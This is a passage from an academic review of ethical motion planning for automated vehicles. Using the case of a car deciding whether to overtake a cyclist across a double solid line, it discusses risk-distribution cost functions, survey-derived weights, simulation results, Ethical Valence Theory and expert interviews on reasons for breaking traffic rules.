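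The definition of dominance also leaves out how likely each column is. The car is no more obliged to cross if a lorry appears once in a million passes than if one appears every other time. A driver deciding whether to pull out would care a great deal about the difference, but a planner can account for it only if it has probabilities to multiply the harms by.

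## Outcomes in the trajectory planner as expected harm and shared risk

To weigh outcomes, a planner must estimate how likely a collision is on each candidate trajectory and how badly it would hurt each person involved. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, multiply the two estimates to get a risk for each road user, and treat choosing a trajectory as deciding how to distribute risk among them. They follow an expert group of the European Commission, which regards crash dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the details and further tests.

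The planner goes through four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for every candidate in the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the cheapest one for a single time step and starts again.

### Collision probability

The planner builds candidate trajectories by combining several sideways positions with several speeds, to be reached in two seconds. Five of each would give 25 candidates. When the car is behind the cyclist, some candidates stay in the lane and others start to pull out. Two seconds is rarely long enough to complete a pass, so the planner mostly compares ways of beginning one. Geisslinger found that planning further ahead brought no significant improvement, but that planning only one second ahead could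 lead the car into dangers the planner had not predicted.

To find the probability of a collision, the planner first predicts where everyone else will go. A neural network takes a map and up to two seconds of past positions, and returns an expected position for each moment with a bell-shaped distribution around it. The planner then adds up the part of that distribution that falls within the area the automated vehicle would occupy:

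$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here $f$ is the predicted distribution of the other road user's position, adjusted for their shape, and the limits mark the edges of the automated vehicle. The distribution covers uncertainty about what other road users will do, but not errors in detecting them. If the cameras miss the cyclist, the planner assigns him no risk.

### The harm model

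Harm runs from 0 for a collision that hurts nobody to 1 for the worst possible injury. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate it from American crash records, using the change in speed that a road user undergoes in the crash. For road user $A$ in a collision with $B$,

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_{rel}}{m_A+m_B} \qquad H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{area}}}$$

where $m$ is mass, $v_{rel}$ is the speed of one road user relative to the other, which depends on both speeds and on the angle at which they collide, and $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_{area}$ are coefficients fitted to the data. The last of these depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

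Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 13 km/h and weighs 90 kg with his bicycle. Their relative speed is 37 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 35 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The model also has separate coefficients for people without a vehicle around them, so the cyclist's estimated harm would be higher even if the two changes in speed were equal.

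Several moral decisions went into this model. It excludes property damage and, as ethics committees require, age, gender and quality of life. In the crash records, an impact on the driver's side looks worse than one on the passenger's side only because the driver's seat is always occupied, so Geisslinger and colleagues treated the two sides as equal.

They also decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. They measure harm as the probability that a crash causes at least a serious injury, level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. Multiplying this by the probability of a collision gives roughly the chance that somebody gets seriously hurt. That makes the numbers easy to interpret, but a broken thigh and a death can count the same, and a close pass that only frightens a cyclist counts as no harm.

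For each trajectory $u$, the planner takes the highest risk that a road user faces at any moment $t$:

$$R_i(u) = \max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

It doesn't add the moments together, because they mostly describe the same possible collision.

### Maximum acceptable risk

The four levels of validity are physically impossible, certain to collide, too risky, and valid. A trajectory is too risky if its risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{max}$. If any trajectories are valid, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility, where mobility covers getting to the destination quickly. If none is valid, it minimises the risk cost alone.

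Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a case much like the one in the Tesla video. Overtaking some cyclists would exceed $R_{max}$, so the car has to stay behind them. Geisslinger also simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with a stream of oncoming lorries. Without a threshold, the car overtook because the penalty for driving so far below its target speed outweighed the penalty for the risk. With $R_{max}$ set to 1 in 10 million, the car waited behind the scooter.

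No amount of saved time can justify a trajectory above the risk threshold while a safer one exists. The right value for the threshold is less clear, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to public debate. They compare it to a speed limit, which also sets how much danger people accept in exchange for mobility. A threshold that looks low for a single trajectory can still allow many injuries. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so a car that drove constantly at a limit of 1 in 10 million per period would seriously injure someone about once every 5,600 hours. A fleet of 10,000 such cars would seriously injure roughly two people for every hour the whole fleet is on the road.

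### Four ways of counting risk

The valid trajectories still distribute risk differently. The simplest policy is to minimise the total, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle and describe as utilitarian. But a lower total can hide a transfer. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system which reduces the number of crashes may still shift harm from people in vehicles to people outside them. The planner therefore combines four costs. For $n$ road users, including the automated vehicle, they are:

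$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_iR_i,\quad 0\le r_i<1$$

- $J_B$, the **Bayes** cost, is the average risk.
- $J_E$, the **equality** cost, is the average difference between two people's risks.
- $J_M$, the **maximin** cost, is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. The exponent $\gamma$ (at least 1) scales it down to match the other costs.
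- $J_R$, the **responsibility** cost, adds up the risks of those who helped to create them, where $r_i$ is person $i$'s share of responsibility.

Geisslinger's dissertation gives the full risk cost as

$$J_{Risk} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

The 2022 preprint misprints the last term as a second $w_BJ_B$, which would cancel the first.

The minus sign looks alarming, because it seems to reward the car for endangering people who are at fault. Combining the first and last terms shows why it doesn't:

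$$w_BJ_B - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i(1-r_i)R_i$$

Since $r_i$ is always below 1, everyone's risk still counts toward the total. If a cyclist is half responsible for a danger, his risk counts half as much in the total, and the other two costs don't discount it.

Responsibility can arise in three ways. A road user may have broken a traffic rule, which the planner infers when the collision would happen somewhere that person could not legally have reached. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because their vehicles create most of the danger on the road. Someone who had more opportunity to avoid the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, also carries more responsibility.

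Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this discount will discourage pedestrians who know that automated cars will stop from stepping out in front of them. They admit that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. Geisslinger adds that people may see the discount as a punishment. Goodall's view that a car should also protect people who are at fault counts against a large $r_i$, though perhaps not against a small one that matters only when two trajectories are nearly equal.

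### Two ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose another car is on the road, and the automated vehicle can either pass the cyclist closely (A) or move over towards the other car (B). The risks below are invented and in units of 0.0001, so 7 means roughly a 7 in 10,000 chance of serious injury.

| | A: close pass | B: wide pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated vehicle | 1 | 4 |
| Other car | 1 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 7 | 4 |
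| Bayes cost (mean risk) | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Equality cost (mean difference) | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| Sum with equal weights | 7.00 | 4.33 |

Minimising total risk favours A, while equality favours B, as does the equally weighted sum of the two. The planner prefers A only if the Bayes cost has more than five times the weight of the equality cost. Compared with A, over 10,000 such passes, B would prevent three serious injuries among cyclists and cause five among the people in the cars, which a utilitarian would find hard to accept. The best argument for B is probably that the passenger gains from the pass and the cyclist does not, but the equality cost takes no account of who gains.

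Unlike the simplified example, the software applies the equality cost separately to the risks of each possible collision. It does this because the automated vehicle can collide with everybody, but the software calculates other people's risks only for collisions with the vehicle. A single figure for the vehicle's own risk would therefore always look too high.

The equality cost can also favour a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose only the automated vehicle and the cyclist are involved, with risks of 1 and 7. The mean is 4 and the difference is 6, so the equally weighted sum is 10. If the vehicle's own risk rises to 2 and the cyclist's stays at 7, the mean is 4.5 and the difference is 5, so the sum falls to 9.5. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With these two costs alone, the objection applies whenever the equality cost has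 more than half the weight of the Bayes cost. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their principles equal weights in their simulations.

Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that the weights mean the same thing in every scene, but this causes a different problem. If a pass adds 6 units to the cyclist's risk, the Bayes cost rises by 3 when he and the automated vehicle are alone, but by only 0.6 when the car also detects eight pedestrians who are in no danger. The mobility cost stays the same, so the bystanders' presence makes the cyclist's safety count for less against the passenger's time, which wouldn't happen if the risks were summed without dividing.

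### Weights from a survey

Geisslinger tried to find weights that people would endorse. In an online survey, participants chose between two ways of distributing risk between two strangers, without knowing which stranger they might be. The survey design follows the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people choose fair principles when they don't know their own place in society.

In one question, option A gives person 1 an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves person 2 safe. Option B gives person 1 a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and person 2 a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm.

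| | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes cost | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Equality cost | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Maximin cost | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The totals are equal, so anyone who chooses A must give more weight to avoiding the worst harm than to equality. Nine such questions narrow down each participant's three weights.

Geisslinger kept the 247 of 273 participants who had spent at least two seconds on every question. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to the Bayes principle, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality. The answers of 80.6% of them were consistent with some set of weights, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that the three principles describe reasonably well how people think about such choices. With these weights, the planner would still choose the wide pass in the example above if it considered only total risk and equality, but by a small margin (2.04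 against 2.07), and levelling down would no longer improve a plan's score.

The averages themselves deserve less confidence. Most participants were men in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. The survey also asked about chances of 20% or 80%, while a planner deals with chances of 1 in 10,000 or less, which people may weigh differently. The question above uses harm directly as its maximin cost, without the exponent $\gamma$ that the planner applies, so a weight of 34.7% may have a different effect in the planner.

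### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of test cases. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. In the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, they found that their planner put the automated vehicle at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and put others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk.

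Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also ran each principle alone. The figures are the harm from all the simulated crashes added together:

| Planner | Automated vehicle | All other road users | Vulnerable road users among them | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
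| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halves the total. The combined planner more than halves the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish one, but slightly increases the harm to its own passengers. This supports the main claim of Geisslinger and colleagues.

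But the Bayes planner did about as well as the combined planner. Its total harm was slightly lower and its harm to vulnerable road users only slightly higher, so in this test the other two principles added very little to plain utilitarianism. The maximin planner's total was nearly as high as the standard planner's, presumably because maximin ignores how likely each collision is. It also caused more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did, though it might seem designed to protect them. Crashes were rare enough that differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

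Adding a maximum acceptable risk made a larger difference. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00, while a stricter threshold of 1 in a million reduced it to 12.73.

That reversal probably reflects a weakness of the simulation. The other road users followed fixed paths without reacting, so a car that slowed down out of caution could be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in real life. Because only the automated vehicle could avoid a crash, it made no sense to assign responsibility to anyone else, and Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the tests. The Technical University of Munich, where Geisslinger worked, announced that it would test the software in street traffic with its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

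### Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism

In 2023 Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo published a comment on the planner, "Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms". According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context, and that these principles may directly conflict in some scenarios.

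The principles do conflict, as the two ways of passing the cyclist show. Geisslinger's dissertation does not answer Kirchmair and Paulo directly, but it defends combining principles on the ground that each goes wrong by itself. Minimising total risk can put all of it on one person. Under equality, the planner can choose certain, severe harm for two people over a tiny risk for one of them. Under maximin, it can choose a certain injury over a slightly worse one that is only half as likely. On this view, the planner needs weights because the principles conflict. This is a fair defence of using several principles, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right way to settle their conflicts.

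The objection about context is harder to answer, and it seems to apply most strongly to maximin. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions and the life prospects of its least advantaged members. The planner applies maximin to the worst injury that might occur in the next two seconds. The person who would suffer that injury need not be badly off in any other respect, or even be the person at greatest risk.

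### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that planners assess risk only from the automated vehicle's side. Suppose an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and may correctly classify the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver did not know it was coming.

They therefore estimate two risks for every pair. One is the risk to the automated vehicle from road user $o$, given what the vehicle can predict about $o$. The other is the risk to $o$, given what $o$ can probably predict about the vehicle. With $N$ other road users, the costs are

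$$J_e = \frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_o d_t\,R_t^{AV\leftarrow o} \qquad J_a = \frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_o d_t\,R_t^{o\leftarrow AV} \qquad J_c = \frac{J_e+J_a}{2}$$

where $w$ is a weight and $d_t$ sets how much each future moment counts. An egoistic planner minimises $J_e$, an altruistic one $J_a$ and a collective one $J_c$. Each also tries to keep to a reference path and speed.

The planners were tested in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or driving on an American highway. Few models exist of how predictable a car looks to other people, so their uncertainty about the car was set by hand to low, moderate or high. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the automated vehicle's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst total because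 it put its own passengers at considerable risk for little further benefit to others.

In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its path, and slowed to take a larger gap when they couldn't. Cyclists usually can't see the car behind them, so such a planner would have a reason to pass a cyclist more cautiously than it would pass a driver with mirrors.

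The percentages need careful interpretation because they compare the planner's own estimates of risk, not injuries, and a planner that minimises collective risk ought to do well on that measure. The other road users didn't react here either. It is also debatable whether a driver's surprise belongs in a collision probability. Surprise is unpleasant and may lead to a bad reaction, but being unable to see a car does not by itself make it more likely to hit you.

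Tolksdorf and colleagues go too far when they write that the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues accounts for none of these asymmetries. Its harm model predicts very different injuries for a cyclist and a driver in the same crash, but the planner does not account for the other person's uncertainty.

### Ethical Valence Theory

All the planners discussed so far add up risks across people. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose Ethical Valence Theory, which avoids this. It assumes that every road user has a claim on how the vehicle behaves, and that the claim is stronger the more severely that person would be injured.

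Each person also has a valence, which measures how much priority the public thinks that kind of person should have. The valence could depend on age or occupation, but a German government commission has ruled out distinctions based on personal features. Evans and colleagues suggest that categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian", ranked by vulnerability, may be acceptable.

A moral profile then determines how claims and valences lead to a decision. Under the "risk-averse altruist" profile, the vehicle protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so puts its passenger at severe risk. Under the "threshold egoist" profile, it protects the passenger unless doing so would severely harm someone with a higher valence. Evans and colleagues leave the choice of profile open.

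Evans and colleagues refuse to add claims together, a restriction they take from contractualism, the view that moral principles must be justifiable to each person individually. Suppose one trajectory puts the passenger at a risk of 5, and another puts three pedestrians at a risk of 4 each. A utilitarian would choose the first because its total risk is 5 rather than 12, while a vehicle that answers the strongest single claim would choose the second because nobody faces a risk above 4. Many people would find the vehicle's choice hard to accept once the number of pedestrians gets large. But Evans and colleagues also write that the vehicle should satisfy as many claims as possible, which seems to require counting people.

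The vehicle applies the theory only when every available action would endanger someone's life or break a traffic rule. In the cyclist case, waiting behind the cyclist does neither, so the ordinary planner selects the action based on performance and efficiency.

Most of the same researchers later defended this division of labour in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023). They argue that machines cannot make ethical decisions, because machines manipulate symbols without understanding them and because a value such as dignity cannot be computed. But they think designers must still consider ethics. Their example is a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but its behaviour is still discriminatory, and its designers should have prevented it. In their view, machine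 ethics is the harmless or minimally harmful behaviour that people impose on a machine.

This is a useful correction to talk of moral machines, but the argument does not fully support the title. Designers still have to choose moral profiles and valences, so the ethical decisions have only moved from the car to the people who program it. It is also doubtful that ordinary driving avoids such choices, on the view that the car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. As Goodall and Krügel and Uhl point out, cars constantly shift small risks between people. Waiting behind the cyclist may keep everyone safe, but a car that passes has to divide some risk between him and the people in the oncoming lane.

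### How utilitarian these planners are

The Bayes cost and collective risk are the utilitarian parts, because they let a larger benefit to one person outweigh a smaller loss to another. However, they cover only a narrow range of outcomes. A full utilitarian calculation would include the cyclist's fear and the delay to the drivers queuing behind. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues includes the passenger's delay, but in a separately weighted mobility cost.

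Equality and maximin limit utilitarianism by making it matter who bears the risk. They remain cost terms, so a large enough reduction in total risk can outweigh them. The planner still judges a trajectory entirely by its possible results, so it is consequentialist, though not strictly utilitarian. Responsibility is harder to classify. Someone who thinks careless people have a weaker claim to protection has a non-utilitarian reason to discount the risk to them, while a utilitarian might accept the discount because it discourages people from stepping into the road.

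The maximum acceptable risk comes closest to a duty, though a utilitarian could support both it and a ban on crossing solid lines because they protect against the car's misjudgements. Ethical Valence Theory departs furthest from utilitarianism because it does not add up claims. Evans and colleagues describe it as a form of consequentialism with contractualist constraints.

A deontologist would notice that the version Geisslinger simulated has no penalty for crossing a double solid line. It penalizes straying from the reference path, but by the same amount whether the line is solid or broken. The lawmaker's reason for painting the line therefore does not affect the choice between waiting and passing, except where crossing is also dangerous.

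## Asking experts which reasons a vehicle should act on

A planner responds only to the reasons its designers build into it, and they can easily leave one out, such as the lawmaker's reason for painting a solid line. To get a fuller list, Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked 18 experts on automated vehicles what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The interviewers then showed them the case of the cyclist and the double line. The final version of the study, published in 2026, adds an analysis to the 2025 preprint and draws stricter conclusions.

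### The interviews

The researchers invited 35 people, first from their own professional networks and then from recommendations by early interviewees. Of the 18 who agreed, seven were in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Their fields included human factors, AI ethics, traffic psychology and safety testing, but only one expert specialised in motion planning algorithms and only one in law.

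The interviews began with three general questions: what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the manoeuvre. The researchers split the answers into separate statements. For each statement, they recorded the behaviour the expert recommended, the reason for it, the people concerned, and the reason's place on the proximity scale. For example, "slow down near pedestrians" is a behaviour, and keeping vulnerable people safe is the reason. If an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers inferred one from the context.

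They divided the scale into normative, strategic, tactical and operational levels, and the coders often disagreed about where a reason belonged. Suryana (2026) measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.77 for the normative level and 0.62 for the tactical level, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level. The coders then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus, but another team might well have placed many of the reasons at different levels. The researchers released *Processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025), so others can check some of this work.

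### Thirteen categories of reasons

The researchers grouped the reasons into 13 categories. The last column gives the levels at which experts described a matching behaviour.

| Category | Example of what an expert asked for | Levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Leave extra room where something blocks the view | All four |
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and road rules | Normative, tactical, operational |
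| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Interaction management | Predict what pedestrians will do and signal clearly | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and avoid seeming threatening | Normative, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to cut emissions | Normative, strategic |
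| Efficiency | Avoid needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers will accept | Strategic, tactical |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical |
| Continuous control | Monitor the surroundings at all times | Operational |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on the driver staying alert | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | Operational |

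Some of these reasons would be hard to write as fixed rules. One expert said that Dutch cyclists usually ride on unless a pedestrian has clearly started to cross, while in California the same behaviour might look immoral. Cyclists in both places may accept "do no harm" and still expect different things from a car.

The last three categories look out of place among the reasons. By the researchers' own distinction, warning a driver before handing over control is a behaviour, and the reason for it is safety. An engineer who gave each category its own penalty could end up counting safety several times.

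All 13 categories had come up by the 14th interview, which the researchers take as a sign that 18 experts were probably enough. This is only weak evidence, because five categories (environmental impact, acceptance and the last three in the table) each come from a single expert. A different group of 18 would probably have produced a somewhat different list, and Suryana and colleagues say that theirs isn't exhaustive.

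### The experts' answers on the cyclist

After the video, the researchers asked the experts what everyone on the road would do next, and why. Some experts also said what the car ought to do, although the researchers had not asked. The counts below come from the experts whom Suryana cites by number, and one expert can appear in more than one row.

| Answer | Experts | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
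| The car will follow the cyclist | At least 5 | Traffic law, safety |
| The car or its driver will overtake | 6 | Saving time, an empty opposite lane |
| The car should follow | 1 | Traffic law |
| The car should overtake | 6 | The cyclist's stress, traffic flow, frustrated drivers and passengers |

Five of the six experts who predicted an overtake thought the human driver would take over to do it. The sixth expected the car to pass by itself, because British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h). If so, the dilemma largely disappears in Britain, because both simulated cyclists ride more slowly than that. Only the specialist in law said that the car *should* stay behind.

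The experts said the car could overtake only if the opposite lane was clear, it left the cyclist enough room, and it put nobody at risk. Those in favour of overtaking thought that a car that kept following would make the cyclist uneasy and hold up everyone behind.

Experts' general principles were a poor guide to what they would say about the case. One human factors researcher had said earlier that a vehicle should follow traffic rules even when it is morally unclear what to do, because the rules are a stable basis for deciding, but then favoured crossing the line. The two answers may be compatible, but an engineer who had heard only the first would have given too much weight to not crossing the line.

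### Ranking the cyclist, the passenger and the policymaker

The researchers also asked the experts to rank the intentions of the passenger (punctuality), the cyclist (a safe distance) and the policymaker (keeping to the lane). One expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter. Of the other 17, 12 ranked the cyclist's intention first and none ranked it last. Five ranked the policymaker's intention first, five ranked it second and seven ranked it last. None ranked the passenger's intention first.

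Only one combination of complete rankings fits these totals:

| Ranking, from most to least important | Experts |
| --- | --- |
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 |

Suryana concludes that the safety of vulnerable people comes first, wider public safety second and individual convenience last. Putting vulnerable people first has strong support. The order of the other two rests on a majority of ten to seven, and the most common single ranking puts the passenger's punctuality above the policymaker's line.

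The rankings also don't settle what the car should do. Suppose the car follows each ranking strictly, so that a lower-ranked party matters only when the options are tied for everyone above. If waiting fails only the passenger and crossing fails only the policymaker, the car would cross under seven rankings and wait under ten. But if following for a long time also fails the cyclist, it would cross under 12 and stay in its lane under the other five. The result depends on how the cyclist feels about having a car behind him, which a cyclist would know better than an expert on vehicles.

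A later question asked the experts to directly rank waiting, squeezing past and crossing the line. Their answers would have been the most useful evidence, but the published analysis ends with the previous question.

### Principles for breaking a traffic rule

Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews:

1. The vehicle must always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users above the interests of better-protected people, including its own passengers.
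2. It should obey the law by default. It may depart from a rule, within careful limits, if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or go against collective interests, for example by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks. Safety must be fully maintained.
3. Any departure should serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the vehicle.

Efficiency, comfort and acceptance can affect the choice only when safety is not at stake.

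In the more permissive preprint, Suryana and colleagues favoured pragmatic action wherever strict obedience to traffic rules hindered comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as the vehicle stayed safe. The car could then have crossed the line to get its passenger to a meeting, but under the final version the meeting alone does not justify crossing. The car should stay where it is if the cyclist is at ease and nobody is waiting behind, but may cross if the cyclist is uneasy, even though crossing saves the passenger the same amount of time in both cases. A planner that follows these guidelines therefore has to estimate the cyclist's unease as well as the gap and the delay.

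The guidelines are still far more permissive than the principles of D'Amato and colleagues, which allow a car to break the traffic code only when it predicts a collision that no lawful trajectory avoids. They are also hard to apply literally. No overtake is free of risk, so "fully maintained" needs a threshold, or at least a comparison with the risk of staying behind, and the interviews provide neither. The third guideline may exclude very little, because almost any overtake does some good for the drivers queuing behind.

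### From an expert's reason to a vehicle's action

Suryana and colleagues say that they collected normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and not motivating reasons, which move somebody to act. Their questions about the cyclist don't fit this aim well. An expert can say that the driver will take over because he doesn't want to be late, or that the car will wait because its makers programmed it to obey the law, without endorsing either action. The coding scheme also defines the levels in terms of people's "motivations or intentions". The best evidence about normative reasons in this part of the study therefore comes from the rankings and the seven experts who said what the car should do.

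Suppose an expert believes that the cyclist's unease counts in favour of crossing. An engineer can conclude that the car should cross only if the expert is right, the unease outweighs the reasons against crossing, and it is appropriate for the car to act on that unease.

Expertise helps most with the facts behind the first of these. A traffic psychologist probably knows better than most people whether a car close behind makes a cyclist ride less steadily, but it is much less clear that she is a better judge of how much unease justifies breaking a law.

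The third condition is easy to overlook. If cyclists regularly hold up traffic on a road with a solid line, that may be a reason for the road authority to build a cycle lane rather than for a manufacturer to program its cars to cross the line. An expert who said she would take the wheel and pass in this situation gave a reason for a driver to act, not for a car to do the same. Mecacci and colleagues' objection to designers who take over the legislator's role applies here too.

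The number of experts who mention a reason is also a poor measure of its importance. If the sample had included six lawyers instead of one, "the car should follow" might have had much more support. The researchers acknowledge that their findings mainly reflect Western views, but the experts' professions could matter as much as their countries.

### Who was missing and how the case was framed

Many of the experts presumably cycle, especially the Dutch ones, but the researchers didn't interview anyone *as* a cyclist or a passenger. Later in the questionnaire, they asked the experts to imagine being the cyclist, which is a weak substitute for asking cyclists themselves. Cyclists are not difficult to find. For *Do cyclists need HMIs in future automated traffic?*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 cyclists in Norway and the Netherlands about the human–machine interfaces through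 which automated vehicles might communicate with them.

The wording of the case probably also helped the cyclist to win. The experts ranked people, but the researchers had given each person a single interest. The cyclist's was safety and the passenger's was punctuality, and hardly anyone would openly rank a meeting above a person's safety. The result might have been different if the passenger had been on the way to hospital, or if the cyclist had been safe and only wanted some peace.

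The invitation may have influenced the general answers as well, since it told the experts that the study was about trade-offs in overtaking.

### Observing choices and eliciting a goal function

Researchers can also watch what people do instead of asking for their reasons. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose between two lanes, with figures of people standing in both. When one person stood in one lane and two or six in the other, only seven participants hit the larger group. Putting the single person on a pavement made little difference. About half the participants were consistently willing to drive off a cliff to save one other person.

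Faulhaber and colleagues suggested that these results could guide the programming of automated vehicles. The experiment is weak evidence for ordinary driving, because participants could not wait, whereas the car behind the cyclist can. Some also said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone.

Later findings were more mixed. According to Suryana and colleagues, Liu and Liu (2021) found that participants favoured vehicles that protect their occupants no matter what. Meder and colleagues (2019) reported that people prefer default actions when judging under risk and uncertainty, which are normal in driving. Researchers at North Carolina State University have since turned to realistic traffic scenarios. They hope to use the results to create algorithms, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International.

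A more ambitious proposal is to derive the planner's objective from society's values. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, call their approach augmented utilitarianism. It aims to minimise harm, defined broadly enough to include ideas from deontology and virtue ethics and the point of view of the person who experiences the outcome. The result is an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, called a goal function, which people can inspect and revise as their values change. In a follow-up, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) argue that such a framework first needs clearly defined moral attributes. Suryana and colleagues give harm, fairness and legality as examples.

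For an engineer, a goal function has an advantage over the interviews because it specifies how much of one goal to give up for another, which a planner requires. The 18 experts said that the cyclist matters more than the meeting, but not how many minutes of delay would justify a slightly closer pass. However, a formula fitted to what most people prefer has the same problem as a list of expert opinions. Most people may be willing to impose a risk on cyclists that cyclists have good reason to reject. Suryana and colleagues also point out that Gros and colleagues illustrated their method with brake failures and other fairly rare situations, so it is still unclear what weights people would choose for a car stuck behind a bicycle.

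## Scoring candidate trajectories against people's reasons

In *Assessing the Alignment*, Suryana and colleagues propose a formula for scoring the candidate trajectories of a car stuck behind a bicycle. The formula scores how well each trajectory satisfies a policymaker, a driver and the cyclist, then adds the three scores. Each person's score has an adjustable weight, so an engineer or a regulator can change who matters most and see which trajectory ranks first.

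### From a single moment to a total

The total score of a trajectory $T$ is

$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_iP_i(T)\qquad P_i(T)=\sum_b\alpha_{ib}F_{ib}(T)\qquad F_{ib}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}f_{ib}(l)$$

At each time step $l$, the function $f_{ib}$ gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well the trajectory satisfies reason $b$ of person $i$, given where the car and everyone else are at that moment. $F_{ib}$ is the average over all $N$ time steps. The weights $\alpha_{ib}$ set how much each reason counts towards a person's overall score $P_i$, and the weights $w_i$ set how much each person counts towards the total. Each set of weights adds up to 1. $B$ is a balance factor that penalises lopsided weights. In the cyclist case each person has a single reason, so with equal weights the total is the mean of the three people's averages.

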